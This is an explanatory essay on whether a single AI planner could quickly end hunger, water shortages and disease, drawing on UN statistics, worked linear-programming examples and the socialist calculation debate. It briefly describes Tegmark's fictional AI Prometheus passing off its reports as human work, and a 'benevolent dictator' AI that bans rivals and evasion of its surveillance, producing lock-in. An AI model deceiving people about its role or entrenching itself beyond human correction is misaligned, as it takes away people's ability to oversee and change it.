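# Could a single AI planner quickly solve hunger, water distribution and disease, and at what cost?

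## What the claim says and what a single AI planner would be

A single planner is one decision-maker that allocates resources for a whole society, and people and machines carry out its decisions. These resources include grain, trucks, water, drugs, land, electricity and nurses' hours. In most countries, markets do much of the allocating, governments do some of it through taxes, budgets and rules, and families, firms and charities do the rest. The communist states of the twentieth century, where ministries set production targets, came closest to having a single planner. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planned economy can allocate resources rationally without market prices, and the argument has reopened because some people now think AI could succeed where the ministries failed.

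The strong form of the claim is that a single AI with authority over a society's resources would, within a few years, end hunger, give everyone clean water, stop epidemics early and maintain order, because it would calculate better than markets and act faster than governments. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a still stronger version as one possible future among several, in which AIs behave like benevolent gods, solve humanity's material problems and supply unlimited abundance. Unlimited abundance would leave a planner very little to allocate, so the first version, in which grain, trucks and nurses still run short, is the one worth examining.

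The answer depends largely on what people mean by "central", "rapidly" and "solve". "Central" describes the planner's authority, not the location of its computers. A planner could run on servers in forty countries and still be central, provided that one plan covers everybody and nobody at a lower level may refuse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is related but stricter. It means a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can permanently fend off every threat to its supremacy, whereas a single planner might cover only one country, and the people there might keep the right to switch it off.

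### The size of the problems

"Rapidly" means within a few years, which is much faster than hunger is falling now. About 645 million people faced hunger in 2025, according to *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, the yearly count that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) produces with four other agencies. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* reports that this is 7.8 percent of humanity, down from 8.6 percent in 2022. The number of hungry people fell by 43 million over those three years. At that pace, and leaving population growth aside, hunger would last about another 45 years. Ending it in five years would require a fall of about 129 million people a year, nine times the current rate.

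FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, told UN News that 510 to 520 million people may still be hungry in 2030, according to a simulation. That simulation implies that hunger will fall faster than it has recently, and it leaves out the weather effects of El Niño. If a planner halved hunger by 2030, nearly 200 million fewer people would be hungry than the simulation projects, but hunger would not have ended. Some would count that as the claim coming true, and it would certainly be a very large welfare gain.

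"Solve" is even less precise. It could mean feeding the 645 million people who are hungry, but there are broader targets. UN News reports that 2.1 billion people are moderately or severely food insecure, meaning that at times they had to compromise on the quantity or quality of their food, and FAO estimates that about 2.7 billion cannot afford a healthy diet. A planner could in principle meet the narrowest target by delivering cereal, but to meet the broadest it would have to raise incomes or lower the price of foods such as vegetables, fruit and milk. "Solve" also doesn't specify how long the solution must last. A month of rations ends a person's hunger for a month, and what happens afterwards depends on why that person had no food, which could be anything from war to poverty.

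The water figures have the same spread. UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) uses data up to 2024 from the monitoring programme that the UN children's fund runs with the World Health Organization (WHO). It reports that 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, which means water from a protected source that is available at home when needed and free of contamination. Of these, 106 million drink untreated water straight from rivers, lakes and other surface sources. Helping the 106 million could begin with a borehole and some chlorine, but meeting the full standard for the 2.1 billion, a group twenty times as large, means a reliable supply at every home.

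For disease, a reasonable headline figure is the toll of the three deadliest infections, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, all of which medicine can already prevent or treat. Together they caused about 2.47 million deaths in 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*, an account of WHO's annual statistics from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Separate counts for 2025 have since come out:

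- Tuberculosis killed 1.1 million people, as Wang (2026), in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*, reported for the Xinhua news agency from WHO's yearly tuberculosis report.
- Malaria killed 634,000, of whom 464,000 were children under five; allAfrica (2026) carried the WHO release.
- AIDS-related illnesses killed 570,000, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000, in UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026), from the UN's programme on HIV.

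That makes about 2.3 million deaths. The sum probably counts some people twice, since tuberculosis kills many people who also have HIV.

These figures are estimates, as the width of the AIDS range shows, and no one has a complete count. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that of the roughly 61 million people who died in 2023, WHO received cause-of-death information for only about 21 million. The cause was specific enough to be meaningful for only about 12 million, a fifth of all deaths. An AI that took charge tomorrow would start with the same incomplete records.

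### Three degrees of control

What an AI could do about hunger, water distribution or disease depends on what it may do without human approval. At the lowest level of control, it only advises. It might warn a ministry which districts will run short of grain in March, and the ministry decides whether to act. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, describes a fictional example. A secretive team at a technology company builds an AI named Prometheus, keeps it off the internet, and uses it as an oracle. Prometheus writes plans and answers questions, while people buy the advertising, hire the staff and put up the buildings.

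The story is fiction and so isn't evidence, but two of its details bear on the claim. First, even in a story about runaway speed, physical work is limited by how fast people and factories can work. The team doubles its money every eight hours while the work stays digital, and it chose digital products partly to avoid slow manufacturing. Better computer hardware takes up to two years, because engineers have to learn the new methods and then build things. Second, an adviser that no one ever overrules is in practice a planner, whatever its legal status. The engineers in the story work from research reports that Prometheus wrote, believing that colleagues at other sites wrote them. The AI's plans therefore determine what a great many people do all day, although nobody has given it any authority.

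At the middle degree, an AI runs one system. In food aid, for example, the AI picks each truck's destination and the truck goes there. The AI doesn't control anything outside that system. Donors set the budget, someone else maintains the roads, and the AI has to accept the price of diesel. If the AI does badly, the damage falls mostly on that service, and people can compare the results with last year's or with those of a neighbouring district that kept its old methods.

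At the highest degree, an AI allocates resources across the whole society. It could take trucks from breweries and give them to food aid, move road crews from the capital to the mountains, switch fertiliser from cotton to maize, and raise drivers' pay to get more drivers. Max, the imaginary planner in a thought experiment by the law professor Edward Parson, has this reach.

Most of the evidence on what AI can do for welfare comes from AI that gives advice or runs a single system. The claim concerns a whole society, and nobody has tried that with an AI. Success at a smaller scale is encouraging but does not by itself show that one planner could manage everything. A food-aid program can buy diesel at the market price without working out how badly hospitals need the same diesel, but a planner for everyone has to work that out too. A district can also be compared with its neighbours, while a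 whole society under one plan has no such comparison inside its borders, so a poor plan could run for years before anyone could show that it was poor.

### Objectives and constraints

Before any planner can calculate, somebody has to give it an objective function and a set of constraints. The objective function is the quantity the planner maximizes or minimizes. The constraints are limits on the plan, such as the grain in store or the trucks available.

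A small invented case shows how they work. A food-aid AI has one month, eight trucks and 100 truckloads of grain, and each load feeds 1,000 people for the month. In a valley there are 80,000 hungry people, and the round trip takes two days. In the mountains there are 40,000, and the round trip takes eight. Eight trucks working for thirty days give 240 truck-days. Write *v* for the loads that go to the valley and *m* for the loads that go to the mountains. If the objective is to feed as many people as possible, the problem is:

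- maximise *v* + *m*
- subject to 2*v* + 8*m* ≤ 240 (truck-days)
- *v* + *m* ≤ 100 (grain)
- *v* ≤ 80 and *m* ≤ 40 (no one gets a second ration)

A mountain load uses four times as much truck time as a valley load, so the best plan supplies the valley first, sending 80 loads there and 10 to the mountains. It feeds 90,000 people. Everyone in the valley eats, three out of four people in the mountains get nothing, and ten loads of grain stay in the store because no truck time is left to move them.

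If the facts stay the same but the AI's objective is to maximize the share of people fed in the worse-served district, it sends 40 loads to the valley and 20 to the mountains. Half the people in each district eat, and the total drops to 60,000. If the AI keeps the first objective but must feed at least 40 percent of each district, it sends 56 loads to the valley and 16 to the mountains, and 72,000 people eat.

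| Instruction to the AI | Valley fed | Mountains fed | Total fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the most people | 80,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Raise the worse-served district's share | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Feed the most, with at least 40 percent in each | 56,000 | 16,000 | 72,000 |

Choosing among these three plans is a judgment about fairness, which somebody has to make before the calculation starts. None of the plans contains a mistake, and a faster computer would only produce the same ones sooner.

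The same example shows why people find the highest degree of control attractive. The food-aid AI has to work within 240 truck-days, but a planner with authority over the whole society could requisition eight more trucks. Sixteen trucks could reach all 120,000 people. Grain would then be the limit, since there is only enough for 100,000, so the planner would look for more grain too. But the extra trucks were already in use, perhaps carrying cement or medical supplies. The objective function now has to include those uses and give each a weight, so a small problem about a valley and some mountains expands to cover the whole economy.

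The size of the problem is itself a difficulty. *Google as God?* (2013), an essay on the promise and dangers of big data, argues that all the computers in the world will never be enough to optimise an economy and society in real time, because the computing effort explodes with the size and complexity of the system. It adds that supercomputers cannot manage even the traffic lights of a large city. This objection applies to finding the best plan, but a planner that settled for a good one would need far less computing, and the claim requires only a plan that beats present arrangements by a wide margin.

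### The benevolent dictator

*Life 3.0* also has a scenario at the highest degree, in a later chapter where Tegmark describes a dozen futures that might follow superhuman AI. In this scenario, "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good, according to *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary for the institute Tegmark co-founded. Crime, disease and poverty are gone. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors with different laws, so that a religious person can live under religious rules and someone else can live for pleasure, but it forbids weapons, evading surveillance and building a rival superintelligence everywhere. The drawback, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, is that people no longer actively shape their own future. Tegmark offers this scenario as a possibility to think through,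 not as a prediction.

The scenario assumes that the planner is competent and well-meaning, so it can help readers consider whether people should want a planner that works, but not whether one would work. The bans on rivals and on hiding from surveillance matter most because together they could produce lock-in, a state in which people living under an arrangement can no longer change it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses surveillance and AI lie detection as mechanisms for lock-in, along with technology that would let people or countries make binding commitments of indefinite length. It also points out that better surveillance could help catch a group plotting a coup, so surveillance might protect a society from one seizure of power but make another harder to reverse.

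There are roughly four positions on the claim. Supporters hold that an AI with authority over resources would make better decisions than markets and faster ones than governments, and that hungry and sick people chiefly lack such decisions. Critics who follow the economist Friedrich Hayek answer that no planner could gather the facts it needs, because they are scattered among millions of people, change from day to day and often are not written down. Others think that the right decisions are already fairly well known, and that money, peace, pipes, trained staff and political will are much scarcer than good plans. Some would reject even a planner that worked, because they think no single system should hold that much power over people who might never get it back.

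## The case for putting one AI in charge of resources

Supporters of a single planner think an AI would have four advantages over markets and governments. It could plan a whole economy with little computing. It could count harms and benefits that market prices leave out. It would have no fortune, family or career to protect. And it could act at once where a dozen ministries, firms and donors now have to agree. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest. The claim about calculation is the oldest and most technical.

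### Planning by optimisation

Depot A holds 60 tonnes of grain and depot B holds 40. District 1 needs 30 tonnes, district 2 needs 50 and district 3 needs 40. The districts need 120 tonnes between them and there are only 100, so somebody goes short under any plan. Suppose the planner scores 10 points for each tonne that reaches a district, and subtracts points for the fuel and truck time each route uses. What remains is the net value of a tonne on each route:

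| | To district 1 | To district 2 | To district 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From depot A | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| From depot B | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Write *a*₁ for the tonnes that go from depot A to district 1, *b*₃ for those from depot B to district 3, and so on. The problem is then:

- maximise 9*a*₁ + 8*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + 6*b*₁ + 9*b*₂ + 7*b*₃
- subject to *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ ≤ 60 and *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ 40 (grain in the depots)
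- *a*₁ + *b*₁ ≤ 30, *a*₂ + *b*₂ ≤ 50 and *a*₃ + *b*₃ ≤ 40 (needs of the districts)
- no quantity below zero

This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all simple weighted sums.

A dispatcher who fills the most valuable routes first sends 30 tonnes from depot A to district 1 and all 40 tonnes from depot B to district 2. A then sends 10 of its remaining 30 tonnes to complete district 2's supply and the other 20 the long way to district 3. This plan scores 790 points and can be improved, although each step looked sensible. If A sends one tonne to district 2 instead of district 3, the score rises by 4. District 2 then has a tonne too many, so B can send one tonne to district 3 instead, which lowers the score by 2. The planner can repeat this double switch, which gains 2 points each time, 20 times until A sends nothing to district 3. The score is then 830,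 and no further switch improves it. Depot A now supplies 30 tonnes each to districts 1 and 2, and depot B supplies 20 each to districts 2 and 3. District 3 bears the whole shortage because it is the most expensive to reach. Spreading the shortage more evenly would require another constraint, as with the valley and the mountains.

The solution also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, which is the amount by which the objective would improve if the planner had one more unit of it. One more tonne at depot B would go straight to district 3, so its shadow price is 7. One more tonne at depot A is worth 6. Driving it to district 3 would add only 4 points, so the planner sends it to district 2 for 8 points and diverts a tonne of B's grain from district 2 to district 3, which loses 2. The shadow price takes all these adjustments into account. Moving a tonne from A to B beforehand would gain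 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if the move itself loses less than that.

Room in a district also has a shadow price, because a district takes no more than it needs. The price is 3 points in district 1, 2 in district 2 and zero in district 3, which still has unmet need. If the planner gave no orders but charged hauliers all these prices and paid them the net value of each delivery, every route in the best plan would break even. The two unused routes would lose money, 2 points a tonne from A to district 3 and 4 points a tonne from B to district 1. So a planner can either direct trucks or publish prices that make the wrong journeys unprofitable, and much of the later argument concerns which it should do.

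### Kantorovich and Lange

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich solved problems of this kind in 1939. A plywood trust had asked him how to divide its work among machines that handled different woods at different speeds, and he saw that allocating farmland and planning freight were the same mathematical problem. He obtained the shadow prices along with the plan, and later urged Soviet planners to use such prices across the economy. Many resisted because shadow prices are based on scarcity, whereas Marxist theory held that value comes from labour.

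The Polish economist Oskar Lange had arrived at prices in a different way. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that a state which owned all the factories and machines would have no market in them, so it would have no prices for them and no way to tell a cheap method of production from a wasteful one. Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set a price for every production good itself and tell factory managers to treat those prices as given and produce at the lowest cost. The board would raise the price of any good that ran short and cut the price of any that piled up. In the grain example, a board that priced depot B's grain at 4 points would find hauliers asking for more than 40 tonnes, and would raise the price until demand fell to 40 tonnes.

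Lange took the idea from Léon Walras, who pictured a market as an auctioneer calling out prices until supply equals demand everywhere. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to planning, explains the reasoning that if an imaginary auctioneer could find efficient prices, a real official could too, and might also aim for a fairer distribution. Lange left consumer goods and labour to ordinary markets, so his planner had less to do than the Soviet ministries.

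Friedrich Hayek objected that no board could collect the scattered facts that lie behind prices. In a reply published posthumously in 1967, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", as quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. He argued that planners could now put the equations into an electronic computer. His reply addresses the difficulty of solving the equations much better than it addresses Hayek's objection about collecting the facts.

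### OGAS and Cybersyn

After Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight, many people outside the socialist countries thought planning might outperform markets. According to a magazine feature from the IMF (2025), the American economist Paul Samuelson was among those who predicted that the Soviet economy would soon overtake that of the United States. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a computer network, later named OGAS, for the entire Soviet economy. Its design had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in large cities and as many as 20,000 at factories and other sites, all exchanging data over telephone lines. According to the Cosmos Institute, the CIA created a special taskforce in response.

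The Politburo declined to fund the full OGAS network in 1970. The finance ministry and the statistical administration had been fighting over who would control it, and individual ministries later built separate systems that could not exchange data. Supporters can fairly say that nobody ever tested OGAS, but it is an awkward precedent for them because much of the trouble came from officials refusing to share control of information, which a faster computer would not have solved.

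Chile got further with less equipment. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help design Cybersyn, a system to coordinate the national economy. QOSHE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes a plan in which factories would send production data to a central network and officials would follow the economy on screens in an operations room. In practice, factories sent their figures by telex to a mainframe in Santiago, where a program compared them with past values and flagged unusual changes.

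In October 1972 Chilean truck owners went on strike against the government, and supplies of food and fuel began to fail. Officials used Cybersyn's telex network to find out where goods were running short, which roads were open and which trucks were still working. They kept essential supplies moving with a fleet that most accounts put at about 200 trucks. This success supports the claim that a centre with fresh information can act quickly. It is little evidence for optimisation, because the people reading the messages made the decisions without solving a linear programme. Cybersyn never allocated the country's resources. Its economic simulator did not guide policy, and its operations room remained a prototype. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), an essay from the Dutch pension manager APG, notes that Pinochet's coup ended the project in September 1973.

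### How much computing a plan needs

Supporters reply to the Soviet record by pointing out that the planners' tools were primitive. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, describes how Gosplan, the state planning committee, tried to match production with consumption by hand, which took months of revisions. The planners were in effect trying to solve one large equation, *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *d* lists the final goods people are to have, *A* is a table of recipes that gives the inputs for each product, and *x* is the total amount of everything the economy must make. One of Samothrakis's recipes is for a cake, which takes half a kilo of sugar, two kilos of flour, three eggs, butter, an oven and two hours of labour. A computer can start with the cakes, add the flour and eggs they require, then add the wheat and chicken feed needed to produce those, and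 so on. In an economy that produces more than it uses up, the additions shrink, and after enough rounds the total is close to exact.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell built a full proposal on this method in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Their planners would count costs in hours of labour. Shops would sell consumer goods at whatever price sold all the stock, and the planners would order more of anything that sold for more than its labour cost. Cockshott and Cottrell argued that the computers of the early 1990s could already balance a plan for millions of goods, because each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others, which leaves most of the recipe table empty.

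In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the harder task of finding the best plan rather than just one that balances. He estimated that, with standard methods, the computing work for a linear programme grows roughly as the number of variables raised to the power 3.5. Doubling the number of goods multiplies the work by about 11, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 32 billion. If a computer takes one minute to plan for 12,000 goods, it would take some 60,000 years to plan for 12 million, a common estimate for the number of distinct products in the late Soviet economy. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko had joked, according to Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?*, that computers would have a complete and balanced plan for the next year ready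 in 30,000 years.

The estimate is a much weaker objection in 2026. The largest supercomputers are at least ten million times as fast as an ordinary 2012 desktop, which would cut 60,000 years to about two days if they could divide the work perfectly, though they cannot. Improved methods matter more than speed, because the power of 3.5 is a general figure for solving to high precision, while newer methods exploit the empty spaces in the table and stop when the answer is good enough. Samothrakis writes that planning with a known table is no longer a computational problem, since modern solvers can find approximate solutions to problems with trillions of states if there are regularities to exploit. For instance, demand for different shoe sizes follows from the ages of the population.

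Shalizi's arithmetic still matters when the plan becomes more detailed, because grain in a northern port in March and grain in a southern village in June need separate variables. Twelve million goods in 1,000 districts over 52 weeks make 624 billion variables, and accounting for breakdowns or bad weather would add more. Some choices, such as whether to build a dam, are also yes-or-no, which takes the problem outside linear programming and can make it enormously harder. An exact optimum for a whole economy therefore remains out of reach, though the available computing power is probably sufficient for a good plan.

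Samothrakis, who favours a form of planning, warns that a planner who started with the recipe table of 2023 would reach 2030 with a perfect 2023 economy, because the table contains only products and methods that people had already discovered.

### Counting what prices leave out

A farmer who pumps groundwater pays for the pump and the diesel but not for the falling water level in the neighbours' wells, so the price of the crop leaves out that harm. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. They can also be good, as when a person who gets vaccinated protects other people. Markets produce too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them. Governments try to correct this with taxes and rules, but they do it one ministry and one harm at a time.

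Parson (2020), in *Max*, argues that a planner's chief advantage over markets could be that it optimises for the whole society. His imaginary AI, Max, would count the effect on the neighbours' wells along with the cost of the farmer's diesel. It could correct the prices of fossil fuels, farm products and water, and the salaries of teachers and nurses, whose work helps many people who never pay for it. It could also remove the extra profit that firms earn by shutting out competitors. Soviet planners barely attempted any of this because they were fully occupied with keeping production going.

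But every correction depends on someone's estimate of a harm that has no market price. Parson concedes that current methods of valuing clean air or a healthy river are crude. He argues that Max could at least copy them, and would then improve them with better surveys and fuller use of the science.

### Three versions of Max

Parson gives Max unlimited computing power to set aside the old dispute over whether a planner could do the calculations. He makes no such assumption about data, which he calls "the weakest and most troublesome link". Max controls production but not consumption, so people still choose their own food, clothes and holidays. Goods are still scarce, many people still work, and firms with human or AI managers still exist.

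"Quantity Max" runs the economy as the Soviet ministries did. Each firm receives workers, capital and materials on a set schedule, along with a quota that specifies what to deliver, where and when. With unlimited computing, all the quantities match. Parson still rejects this version because of the managers. Managers need some discretion to be of much use, but they can use it for private ends by lowering quality, skimming off materials, mistreating workers or dumping waste, so long as Max cannot detect it. More computing does not help when the manager has the relevant information and gains by hiding it. Samothrakis gives the example of a factory with an order for 100 loaves of bread, which has every incentive to cut corners. If the planner writes a more detailed specification, the factory finds a more sophisticated way to cheat.

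Much of this objection depends on human managers. Parson accepts that the problem would change if separate AIs ran the firms, and that it would be limited to individual workers if firms disappeared and everyone answered directly to Max. He doubts that either change would remove it entirely. Quantity Max would also force people to produce and exchange, and possibly to work, which Parson considers unacceptable in itself.

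In Parson's "Price Max" scenario, an AI planner called Max sets the price of everything firms buy and sell, much as Lange's board would have done, and lets firms decide what to do. Managers keep a good part of the profit, so both they and society gain when they find a cheaper input or reduce waste. But Max has to suppress black markets and know everything that goes into a correct price, from the condition of the machines to the tastes of the customers. Parson thinks much of this data may now exist, especially inside large firms, but he asks why Max should go to such trouble to reproduce prices that markets already generate.

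Parson's preferred version, "Pigovian Max", starts with the market price and adds a tax or subtracts a subsidy. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities by the harm they do to outsiders. Suppose a well owner and a farmer agree on 20 cents for a cubic metre of water, and the AI, Max, estimates that pumping it costs the neighbours 15 cents. The farmer sees a price of 35 cents and decides whether to buy. If a vaccine costs 5 dollars and each dose gives other people 4 dollars' worth of protection, the buyer pays 1 dollar. Parson suggests that buyers could see the adjustment on a phone or a shop display, and that the state could collect it at each stage of production, like value-added tax.

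Max needs a social welfare function to do more than correct harms and excess profits. Parson thinks four settings might come close to specifying one: how much weight the worst-off receive, how much the future counts relative to the present, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh material consumption against goods such as a clean environment. A legislature could debate and vote on these four settings, but it could hardly do the same for millions of production targets.

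Parson found no insurmountable obstacle to this version, given his assumptions. It is the most carefully worked-out case for an AI in charge of an economy, but it falls well short of showing that one could solve hunger and disease. Pigovian Max adjusts prices and does not deliver goods, and Parson remarks that Max looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a replacement for the market. A correct price for maize does not feed a family with no money. Max could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, but Parson leaves the general distribution of income outside the thought experiment. Max also might not be quick, because a correction that would close down whole industries might have to be phased in slowly to limit the disruption.

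### An official without interests

An official who controls grain or medicine can sell it, send it to a home region or hold it back until an election. An AI has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. In its strongest form, the argument also applies to honest institutions. Ministries defend their budgets and firms pursue their shareholders' profit, while a planner could treat a tonne of grain the same way whoever asked for it. Parson expects Max, a hypothetical AI planner, to spend nothing on the lobbying and manoeuvring firms use to try to gain market power.

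The argument that an AI planner would be incorruptible is strongest for the work of officials who carry out a policy. It is much weaker for the choice of objective function, because the people who make that choice have interests. Parson calls capture the biggest risk in setting Max's objective, because anyone who could tilt his decisions even slightly would have unprecedented power, and his apparent neutrality might conceal it. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, the economist Daron Acemoglu once suggested that corruption might be a greater obstacle to AI planning than feasibility. An incorruptible planner would resolve that concern only if the people who instruct it were also incorruptible.

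### Acting without negotiation

After a flood, a ministry may own the grain, the army may own the trucks, a provincial governor may control the road, and foreign donors may provide the money. Any of them can delay the delivery. A single planner would issue one instruction and revise it if a bridge failed an hour later. Supporters can cite the centrally coordinated campaign that eradicated smallpox, or the Chilean government's coordination of trucks during a 1972 strike.

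Electricity grids are a working example of fast central calculation. In the United States, regional grid operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, for each location and sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. They then use a mathematical program to choose which power stations run, and revise the schedule as conditions change. The Streetwise Professor post compares this to Lange's market socialism. It shows that one system can direct hundreds of owners' plants minute by minute, to almost everyone's benefit. But the grid handles one product, the wires already exist, and the program starts from bids by companies risking their own money.

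### The argument in 2026

Businesspeople as well as socialists have argued for AI planning. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted that planning would grow over the coming decades because data would let people find the market's invisible hand. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela quote him at the start of a sceptical paper on "technosocialism", according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023). Boing Boing's *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* (2017) describes a version from economists at Sichuan University in which the state owns all substantial assets and machine learning informs the central plan. Like Pigovian Max, this version keeps a form of market, in which producers and buyers meet on managed platforms modelled on eBay and Alibaba.

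In August 2026 *The Economist* reported that Chinese economists were seriously considering AI as a cure for the chronic shortages of socialist economies. Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), a Russian state media summary that mixes the magazine's report with its own comment, says that some of these economists have ties to state planning, but does not name them. It also describes the pyramids of tinned seaweed in Soviet shops, which resulted from a five-year plan to mass-produce a food few people wanted. Better demand forecasts might well have prevented this. The article is evidence of interest in AI planning, but it does not report any trial of it.

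The same month, *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu argued that AI could make possible a socialist planned economy that was "never remotely realistic — until now" (reproduced in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). He argues that AI can gather prices and quantities from vast numbers of transactions, giving a planner far more information than Gosplan had. It might then go beyond prices by predicting what people want and need, and who can produce it at what cost, better than a price could summarise. As evidence, he cites how accurately online algorithms already infer people's preferences.

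Sandbu's proposal is bolder than Lange's or Parson's because its planner might eventually do without prices. Lange's board would find them by trial and error, and Pigovian Max would take them from the market. The Streetwise Professor post points to a difficulty in moving from collecting prices to doing without them. Once an AI allocates the resources itself, the transactions that produced those prices no longer take place. The plan would then depend on how well the AI could predict wants and costs that people no longer revealed by buying and selling.

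## The case that a central planner cannot get the knowledge it needs

In the example with two depots and three districts, the planner had every figure before it began. Critics of planning argue that nobody could supply such figures for a whole economy, however fast the computer. The economist Don Lavoie named this the "knowledge problem" in 1985, according to Econlib, but the argument goes back to Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek.

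### Mises on the means of production

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) limited his objection about missing prices to goods used to make other goods, such as iron, land and locomotives. He accepted that citizens of a socialist state could trade their rations, even using money, and that if smokers gave five cigarettes for a cigar, the ration office would have to respect that rate.

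Mises's main example was a new railway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a direct route needs 5,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while a route around the hills needs 8,000 tonnes and 1 million hours. If steel costs $600 a tonne and labour $10 an hour, the direct route costs $23 million and the longer one $14.8 million. If labour costs only $1 an hour, the direct route is cheaper, at $5 million against $5.8 million. Engineers can design both routes, but a planner without prices can't tell which is cheaper, because it doesn't know how scarce steel is compared with labour.

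Mises also rejected hours of labour, the unit Cockshott and Cottrell later proposed, as a substitute for prices. He imagined two products that each take ten hours to make, including the work that goes into their raw material, but one uses twice as much of that material as the other. Labour accounts would value them equally, even if the material is running out.

Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out the argument in three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them. Without a market, there are no exchange ratios to show how scarce each of them is. Without those ratios, nobody can calculate which projects are worth doing. The claim that only a market can produce the ratios is the weak point, because a linear programme yields shadow prices without one, and Lange's planning board could post prices and correct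 them. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, defends the tradition of Mises and Hayek but concedes that Mises put too much weight on a common unit of account. China is also a problem for Mises's argument. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that its economy grew fast despite weak property rights, partly because firms that had met their state targets could sell the rest of their output freely.

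So a planner can have prices without private owners, but shadow prices are only as accurate as the figures used to calculate them. If the records show 40 tonnes of grain at depot B but it holds only 34, the programme will plan as if the missing 6 tonnes were there.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind could ever have all the information needed to work out the best use of resources, though he granted that anyone who had it could do so by logic alone. He meant mainly knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which warehouse has a surplus that could cover an interruption in supply, rather than scientific knowledge, where a panel of experts might well know best. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of cargo ships.

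This knowledge goes out of date quickly. A plan could run for years if nothing changed, but when a supplier fails to deliver, somebody else has to step in the same day. National totals look steady because people make thousands of these small adjustments, and a planner who watches only the totals will miss them. Statistics also lump together things that differ. A figure of forty tonnes at depot B includes both the damp sacks by the door and the dry ones at the back, but the storekeeper knows which sacks have to leave this week. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make such decisions.

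But the storekeeper doesn't know what is happening in the next province. Hayek argued that prices convey what people in his position need to know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else without needing to know about the mine. Hayek didn't think these adjustments were perfect, and he accepted that prices carry less information when they are slow to move.

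The price system also measures hunger poorly, because prices reflect what people can pay. A family with no money barely affects the price of maize, however hungry it is. A planner could learn more about that family's need from a decent household survey than from grain prices. Hayek's argument is stronger on the supply side, where the planner has to find the grain, the sacks and a working truck.

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines also argued that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that anyone gathering it for one centralised intelligence faces the difficulty Hayek described. Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice and can't easily put into words, such as the sound of a pump that is about to fail. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes the company's passage from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

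### When the planner replaces trade

Hayek's followers have since made the stronger claim that much of the data a planner would need does not exist until people trade. A shopkeeper who cuts the price of millet to see whether customers will give up maize learns something that nobody knew before, including the customers. For this reason, the economist Lynne Kiesling separates knowledge from data in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. In her account, people perceive, interpret and judge, and they produce data when they act on their judgments in a market.

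This idea underlies Craig Pirrong's objection to Martin Sandbu, published on the blog Streetwise Professor in August 2026. Pirrong argues that a planner that replaces trade loses the prices it learned from. A planner might learn from ten years of sales records how farmers choose between a pump and a second ox. If it then assigns the pumps and oxen itself, it learns only that the farmers received them. The old records become less useful as machines break and workers find better ways to use the ones they have. Pirrong adds that some preferences hardly show up in shopping data, such as how much pay a person would give up for a free afternoon, which may change from day to day.

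The objection is serious for a planner that replaces all trade, as Sandbu's might eventually do. It is much weaker against one that leaves shops open, because people would still reveal what they want by what they buy. Parson's Max avoids most of the problem by starting from market prices. A planner could also experiment by offering pumps on different terms in different districts and recording who takes them, but that would mean rebuilding part of the market to get its data.

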